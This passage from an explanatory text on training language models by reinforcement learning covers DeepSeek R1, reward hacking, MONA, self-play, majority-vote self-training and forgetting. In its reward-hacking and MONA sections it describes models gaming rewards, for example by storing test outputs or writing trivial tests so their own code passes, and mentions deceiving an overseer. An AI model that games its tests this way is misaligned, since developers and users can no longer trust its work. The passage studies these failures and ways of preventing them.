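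During training, words associated with checking one's work, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, but became common after about step 8,000. Nobody had written examples of this behaviour for the model or rewarded it directly.

The behaviour may still have come partly from people, because the base model's pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. To test whether copied reasoning was necessary, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have learned from its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version that its developers had trained to follow instructions. Gains of this kind therefore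 don't require copied reasoning, though human mathematics in the pretraining text remains a likely source. The result also depended heavily on the starting model, since DeepSeek's earliest attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's pretraining text, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward also did not penalize switching between them. The KL penalty might have kept the text closer to human writing, but DeepSeek made it very weak by setting $\beta$ at 0.001. That is a fiftieth of the smallest value in the earlier preference example, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first replacement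 the penalty measured departures from a model that reinforcement learning had already changed.

### The stages added for R1

To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek brought back human judgement at several points. It started with thousands of R1-Zero's solutions and kept only those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this material and applied reinforcement learning again.

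During this stage it added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

Excluding the format reward, a correct answer earns 1 to 2 points and a wrong one earns 0 to 1. A wrong answer in perfect English therefore can't score higher than a correct one in mixed languages. The language reward can still have a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question are correct, seven are entirely in English and one is 90 per cent in English. The accuracy rewards are equal, so the language reward alone determines the advantages. By the group formula, the mixed attempt gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as if the mixed attempt had been the only wrong one.

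DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell only slightly, at least in a model of this size. However, the reward is based only on counting words, so reasoning written entirely in English could receive the full reward and still be impossible to follow.

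DeepSeek then used the improved model to generate reasoning examples, keeping about 600,000 correct ones after filtering out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. As Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the company then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000. R1 therefore took none of its parameters from R1-Zero, which influenced it only through the text used in training.

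In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek combined the automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. For the helpfulness data, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times with the order randomised. The company selected pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model also examined the reasoning.

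| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Following explicit instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General questions, rated by a model (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

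Training on the rewritten reasoning made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at competition mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the decline in mathematics to the small number of rewritten examples. Later stages restored the AIME score, but R1 remained 9 points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. Because the stages changed so many things at once, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from making the reasoning readable.

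The rewriting also made the model seem more human. DeepSeek preferred first-person reasoning because users find it more engaging, and R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the style mostly reflects its engineers' choices. R1's readable reasoning is therefore partly a learned style and doesn't by itself show how the model reached its answer.

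### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the reward's designer intended. For example, if a sorting exercise tests a program on only three lists, a program that stores the three correct outputs will pass without being able to sort. The test correctly checks those three cases, but they don't cover everything the designer wanted the program to do.

When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose over time while the policy's performance in programming competitions fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Gao and colleagues measured the same problem, overoptimisation, but it can also affect written rules and tests. The stock reassurances that Bai and colleagues found are a mild example. They apparently scored well with a reward model trained to apply the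 constitution, although no principle was meant to produce them in nearly every reply.

A test that works well on easy tasks may fail on hard ones, even if its flaw is no bigger. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the ratio of honest solutions to hacks stays the same. Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly in 10 per cent of its attempts and passes through a loophole in 1 per cent. If $\beta$ is small enough for nearly all answers to pass, about 9 per cent of them will use the loophole. If the model solves a harder problem honestly in only 0.1 per cent of its attempts and still uses the loophole in 1 per cent, that share rises to about 91 per cent. Real training may change this ratio, because early random successes can make either kind of answer dominate.

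In DeepSeek's experience, fixed rules are harder to exploit than learned reward models. But preventing cheating is not enough, because an automatic test also has to cover the other qualities its writer wants. R1-Zero's reasoning was unreadable even though this was not a way of exploiting the reward. DeepSeek wanted people to be able to follow the text, but the reward did not cover readability beyond the required tags.

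### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

One way to narrow the gap is to judge each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Suppose a solution has five steps, and an error in the fourth cancels out an error in the second. An outcome reward gives all five steps the same credit because the answer is right, while a process reward gives lower scores to the second and fourth.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared these approaches on school mathematics. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and scoring outcomes required less human labelling. Correct reasoning, however, required either human feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent, an improvement that checking only final answers would not have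 revealed.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on outcomes, and the solutions it picked were correct for 78 per cent of a set of test problems. They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and did not train a model to maximize its scores, so their result doesn't show how accurate the scores would remain under such training.

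DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which scores each step of reasoning, but gave it up for three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and a policy learns to exploit the reward model. People could label the steps and avoid some of the errors of automatic labelling, but they couldn't keep up with millions of attempts. DeepSeek still found the model useful for ranking finished answers, which agrees with the result of Lightman and colleagues.

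Scoring steps could also favour readable reasoning, since people can't confirm a step they can't follow. If a model does the scoring instead and accepts steps that no person understands, the incentive to write clearly disappears. However, human annotators may reject a valid argument merely because it is unfamiliar.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Even when each step looks harmless, a series of steps can amount to a reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this problem. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, including those that arrive much later. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run:

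$$\text{ordinary credit} = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA credit} = r_t + a_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the overseer's approval of that step.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that must pass them. Under ordinary training, the model can get more reward by writing tests that are easy to pass. If demanding tests lead to success 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests always do, ordinary training gives the demanding tests a score of 0.6 and the trivial ones a score of 1. If the overseer's approval is 0.8 for the demanding tests and 0.2 for the trivial ones, MONA favours the demanding tests, because the code's later success no longer adds to the score for writing the tests. In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write easy tests, and MONA prevented this hack without anyone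 having to recognise it.

MONA doesn't stop a model from deceiving the overseer within a single step, and its approval scores can contain errors like any other reward. It also makes the model somewhat less capable. If a strange first move leads to an excellent result that the overseer could not foresee, MONA gives the move no credit, while ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce it. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the task. A surprising move in a board game can do little damage, but when an AI system edits important software, its developers may prefer a weaker plan that they can evaluate before the system carries it out.

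## Rewards the system generates for itself

Developers can base a model's reward on an outside standard, such as a stored answer, a software test or an overseer's approval, or compute it from the system's own behaviour. In self-judging, the model marks its own answers, while majority voting rewards its most common answer. In self-play, a program learns from the results of games against itself. Confidence rewards rise with the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text. Some systems also write their own tasks. No person looks at an answer during training in any of these cases, but people still supply the starting materials.

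| Source of the reward | What sets the score | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The result of each game | The rules, including the scoring |
| Self-judging | The model's own grade | The base model, any later training, the questions and the grading instructions |
| Majority vote | Agreement among the model's answers | The base model, the questions and the rule for comparing answers |
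| Confidence | The model's own probabilities | The base model and the questions |
| Self-written tasks with a code executor | The output of a program | The base model, the programming language and the rules for a valid task |

### Go without human games

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explained how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. For each position, a neural network outputs a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the winner, $v$. A search guided by the network then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which yield better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays complete games against itself in this way, and training minimises

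$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss that developers use with human demonstrations, except that the search supplies the moves to copy. A better network strengthens the search, which in turn gives the network better moves to copy.

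Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. In 54.3 per cent of positions, it chose the move a professional had played, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-trained network. Yet the self-trained program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

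A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This match is more informative about the value of human data, because Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but was first trained on human games. Master also used hand-designed features, so the result does not isolate the effect of the human games.

The self-trained network matched about half of professionals' moves without having seen a human game, which suggests that much of expert play follows from the rules. The larger network matched slightly more, 51.3 per cent. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences, then later favoured variations that professionals hadn't known. It mastered "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, only late in training.

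### Diplomacy and human conventions

In two-player games like Go, where one player wins exactly when the other loses, a sound self-play method approaches a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate, because many conventions may work and people use only a few of them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since programs that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not arrive at English.

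In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously and can use their units to support one another's. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. An earlier program from Meta, DORA, had learned entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but it played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

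Starting from human play did not fix this. A variant of DORA that began with networks trained on human games still moved away from human play during self-play. In matches among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for DORA. An average player scores one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept human play in the objective throughout training. They trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate people, froze it, and subtracted a penalty from each player's expected score $u$ for departing from it:

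$$\tilde{u}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$$

This has the same form as the KL-penalised objective for language models. Suppose people support an ally 90 per cent of the time and attack 10 per cent of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. If the other players' moves stay fixed, the best policy attacks 23 per cent of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 99.96 per cent of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.01.

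The program, Diplodocus, used a range of values for $\lambda$ to plan for all seven players, but chose its own moves with a very low one. This let it predict fairly human behaviour from the others and still search for strong replies. Diplodocus-High, one of its two versions, trained with stronger penalties than the other.

The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six anonymous people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour to discourage them from colluding.

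| Program | Training | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the human-play penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of penalties | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Learning to beat a model that imitates people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents, and covers participants with at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much more certain, at 14 points with a standard error of about 5. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as both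 the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Human data had opposite effects in Go and Diplomacy. A Go program could discard human conventions because it didn't need its opponent's cooperation, but a Diplomacy program had to anticipate what people would do.

### Models that grade their own answers

Language models have no final score as board games do, so researchers looked for a substitute in the model itself. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, grades them according to a written instruction, and learns to favour the ones with the best grades. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues as an example of models improving by judging their own responses. Because the same model writes and grades the answers, a change in its preferences during training can affect both the answers and the grades.

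Self-judging is most promising when an answer is easier to check than to find. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression and then judged whether it was correct. Around step 200, its judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and the true success rate kept rising.

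The result depended on earlier training. A small model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent with either of two grading prompts. The corresponding base model improved with only one of them. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because checking an answer takes only arithmetic. A model would probably grade essays less reliably.

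### Learning from the majority

Voting works when a model's correct answers agree more often than its mistakes do. If a model is right in 40 per cent of its attempts and its errors are spread over many different numbers, the correct answer will usually win the vote, which makes the winning answer a better training target than a typical attempt. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used voting for test-time reinforcement learning, where a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the answers, then takes the same test. For each question, they sampled 64 responses to find the most common answer and trained on 32 of them with GRPO.

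| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The method didn't always help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became slightly worse at science, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on the AIME. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests whose questions it had not trained on, so it was not just memorising its own votes. Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models surpassed the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. The model votes again at every training step, so the votes can improve as it does.

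In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied much the same reward to larger training sets. On two sets of competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its starting accuracy, matching its peak when trained on the correct answers. On a third set, DAPO, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at three-quarters of the level reached with correct answers, then fell sharply while the reward jumped.

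### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. A model makes eight attempts. Four give 12, two give 15 and two give other wrong numbers. If attempts were rewarded for matching the stored answer, GRPO would reinforce only the two that gave 15. Under a majority-vote reward, each attempt that gave 12 has an advantage of +1 and every other attempt has −1, including the two correct ones.

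To see what repetition does, let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer after $k$ rounds. He and colleagues derive its value if training fully optimises the KL-penalised reward in each round, starting from the latest policy:

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and the proportions above, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority answer, 12 | Correct answer, 15 |
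|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that they produce the same result if the majority answer doesn't change and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. The model becomes certain of whichever answer it gave most often at the start. If the majority answer had been 15, the same calculation would have made the model certain of the correct answer.

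The outcome also depends on whether the KL penalty's reference model stays fixed. In this calculation, it changes after every round. A reference fixed at the starting policy would limit the share of 12 to 73 per cent, much as the frozen human policy restrained Diplodocus. But a fixed reference helps only if the penalty is strong enough. Shafayat and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001, so a policy would have to diverge from the reference by 1,000 nats before the penalty cancelled a reward of 1.

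*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to miss that answer. If a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, a vote among three attempts is wrong 35 per cent of the time, and a vote among 63 only about 5 per cent. More attempts would not help with the example above, where the model's most probable answer is 12.

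### How self-training collapses

A wrong majority on one question does limited damage, but in a collapse the model learns to make its answers match on every question. Shafayat and colleagues found that their model eventually wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. They point out that this policy is optimal for the reward, because identical answers always win the vote.

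*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a more readable example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. Both attempts earned full reward. The model could evidently still do some of the science, but the reward did not require its final answer to follow from its working.

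Confidence rewards fail in other ways, which follow from their formulas. For an answer of $n$ tokens, two common versions are

$$r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities is 0.35 for 10 tokens but 0.00003 for 100, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging the log probabilities removes that incentive, but the model can then raise its reward by padding an answer with repeated phrases. If the tokens in those phrases have a probability of 0.99, they raise the average from −0.105 towards −0.010. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with these rewards, the product led to very short answers and the average led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting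 and with self-certainty, a measure that rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform.

He and colleagues tuned five such rewards and found that nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with their most stable settings for majority voting, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps. How soon this happened depended heavily on the starting model. When they trained seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, the accuracy of the reward fell below 1 per cent after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from ordinary training on correct answers.

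In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The model with 32 problems was trained on each one 600 times, so repetition alone cannot be the cause of the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a model can adjust to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. They found that the model trained on 32 problems diverged from the starting model about half as much as the one trained on 512. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes a related mechanism, in which errors on different problems reinforce one another through shared parameters.

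Several methods make it harder for a model to earn reward by agreeing with itself on a wrong answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares votes on a question with votes on a rephrased version. Training with this method stayed stable on three Qwen models whose accuracy fell sharply under ordinary voting. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires a stronger consensus before rewarding an answer and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, which can overrule a wrong majority answer.

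Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with correct answers to detect when accuracy peaks. Someone must supply those answers, so this brings back human judgement. A few hundred answers can then determine which version of the model people use, even though the reward doesn't use them.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The calculation for a single question leaves out the effect of training on many questions at once, which Wilson and colleagues argue dominates. Each update combines the changes from a whole batch, and at practical batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. In their first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the 256 questions, but the combined update still increased expected accuracy on 82 per cent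 of those 76.

Wrong votes do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because they largely cancel out while correct votes tend to reinforce one another. Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting correct labels in two ways and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they reversed 20 per cent of labels at random, the estimated cosine remained about 1. When they reversed the same share based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and when they reversed 31 per cent this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

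The pattern of errors can therefore matter more than their number. In mathematics, majority-vote errors were nearly as unrelated as random noise. Wilson and colleagues expect worse results where one misconception affects many questions. A model that has absorbed a popular myth from human text might make the same mistake on hundreds of questions, and those votes would not cancel out.

Training improved the model's answers to questions it had never practised. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, but training with correct labels raised it to 84.5 per cent.

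These findings are compatible with eventual collapse. The runs lasted only 20 steps, far fewer than the 1,000 or so in the longest runs by He and colleagues, and there were already warning signs. The gap between the vote reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. Errors from successive steps also tended slightly to point the same way, and a small shared error that is harmless in one update can build up over hundreds.

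### Tasks that the model writes for itself

Majority voting still needs a supply of questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes that requirement by having one model both set and solve programming tasks. For example, the model might propose the input [1, 2, 3] and a program that doubles the numbers in a list and reverses their order. A code executor runs the program and returns [6, 4, 2]. The model can then practise predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that gives the output, or writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

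The executor also rejects tasks with invalid syntax, unsafe operations or outputs that change from one run to the next. Unlike a majority vote, it can show that an answer is wrong even when all the model's attempts agree. If all eight attempts predict [2, 4, 6] but the code returns something else, a majority vote rewards all eight, while the executor rewards none.

"Zero" here refers to task data, and the method still relies on a good deal of human input. It starts from a pretrained base model, which also generates the first tasks. People designed the programming language, the three types of task and the rules for accepting tasks. Those choices limit practice to problems that a short program can express, much as the rules of Go limit AlphaGo Zero to Go.

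Other systems combine self-written tasks with majority voting. In R-Zero, one model writes problems and gets the highest reward when a second model is about 50 per cent confident in its answers. The second model then learns from the majority vote among its own answers. This keeps the problems suitably difficult but does not ensure that the majority answer is correct.

### Whether human influence disappears

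Training a model on its own votes can increase the influence of the human writing it learned from, even though people add no new information about the answers. Suppose a base model gives a correct answer 41 per cent of the time and a common misconception 39 per cent. By the calculation for a single question, training on votes drives the correct answer towards 100 per cent. If slightly different pretraining text had reversed the two figures, the misconception would have gone towards 100 per cent instead, so a two-point difference in what the model learned from human writing becomes a difference of nearly 100 points in its outputs.

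A collapse can break this link between human writing and the model's answers. When a model answers 0 to every science question, its final answer no longer depends on what people wrote about sucrose or wheels. A system trained by self-play from scratch never has this link, because it doesn't learn from human writing.

He et al. argue almost the opposite for language models, that such rewards only sharpen preferences the model already has. They trained a model with a confidence reward on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Other results fit this view. Wilson et al. note that Qwen models, which most of these experiments use, improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the early gain may also come from learning the expected answer format.

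The claim is too strong if it means a model can never correct an initial mistake. He and colleagues themselves trained a model separately on six problems where the answers it rewarded were mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. The 13 corrected majorities that Wilson and colleagues found are further evidence. These improvements could still come from making existing skills easier to use, since the model received no new mathematics from outside.

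The size of the gains supports that reading. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, majority-vote training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. When the model could vote over 64 attempts, majority-vote training added only 2.6 points, while training on correct answers added 9.9. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt an answer it could already reach in 64.

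## How long human influence lasts through further training

Neural networks often lose old abilities while learning a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers keep training a language model long after it has learned from human text and feedback, so the lasting effect of that text and feedback depends on how much of what the model learned from them remains after each later stage.

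### Forgetting under two objectives

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when it learns the same task by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by testing the Qwen model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers.

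Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss elsewhere. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry.

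Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. They tested it most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to label pictures of digits and clothing. They trained this network further only to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even label as correct for an even digit. Over about 500 runs per method, a quadratic function of the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, the divergence explained 71 per cent.

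Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on demonstrations can move a model by different distances, even when both make it answer correctly every time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of three wordings, with probabilities of 30, 19 and 1 per cent, and is wrong the other half of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally can double all three, to 60, 38 and 2 per cent. The divergence of the trained policy from the starting one is then $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. If a demonstrator always uses the third wording, fine-tuning moves all the probability there, and the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.01) = 6.6$ bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point, under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet.

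How much a model forgets seems to depend more on how far training moves it from its starting point than on the training method. For the digit task, the researchers could calculate which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the starting network. A network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Demonstrations can therefore cause little forgetting if they resemble what the model already tends to write, but a person writing an answer usually doesn't know what that is. Other models wrote many of the demonstrations in these experiments (DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry), so the results don't show how far human demonstrations would have moved the model.

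### Learning from the model's own outputs

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in models from two families. The table gives the change in accuracy on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
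| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The losses extended to behaviour that developers usually teach with human feedback. The other tasks included two safety tests, and Chen and colleagues also compared the models' conversational answers with GPT-4's. Before this training, Llama won 41.6 per cent of these comparisons. It won 11.6 per cent after fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions and none after fine-tuning on Countdown. After reinforcement learning on the same two tasks, it won 41.2 and 42.0 per cent respectively.

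Reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour better than supervised fine-tuning does. One might expect the opposite, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on a few good answers, whereas fine-tuning spreads it over everything in the target distribution. Chen and colleagues investigated this using bell curves, with an ideal policy that had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model being trained had only one curve, reinforcement learning did forget more. By the time the model had learned the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under fine-tuning. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other almost untouched. Fine-tuning took probability from the old curve to cover the new target, and the overlap fell by 0.12.

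Chen and colleagues think a language model is more like the model with two curves, because it has many separate kinds of behaviour. But in their simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new target further from anything the model already did.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, and the researchers tested which of them explained why it causes less forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama was learning to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's group average learned less but still forgot little. The remaining explanation was the source of the training text, which in reinforcement learning is the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues also concluded that this source matters. When they trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong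 ones, it forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from sources other than the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

The training text has to come from a fairly recent version of the model, since correct answers from the starting model were not enough to prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers before each pass through the training prompts, it matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting.

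*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more detailed explanation, based on individual tokens. It identifies "confident conflicts", places where a model assigns very high probability to one next token and the demonstration contains a different one. Text generated by the model itself contains few of these. Leaving them out of fine-tuning nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. It also makes demonstrations less useful for changing the model's confident predictions, because the method ignores the tokens where the demonstrations contradict them.

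### How much of the gap comes from training settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting than these experiments suggest. On a tool-use task, they lowered the learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the parameters) and the batch size (the number of examples that contribute to each change). This reduced accuracy on the new task by about 1 point but preserved 9.3 points more of the model's earlier performance. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues saw the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. With different settings, fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy and caused essentially no loss elsewhere.

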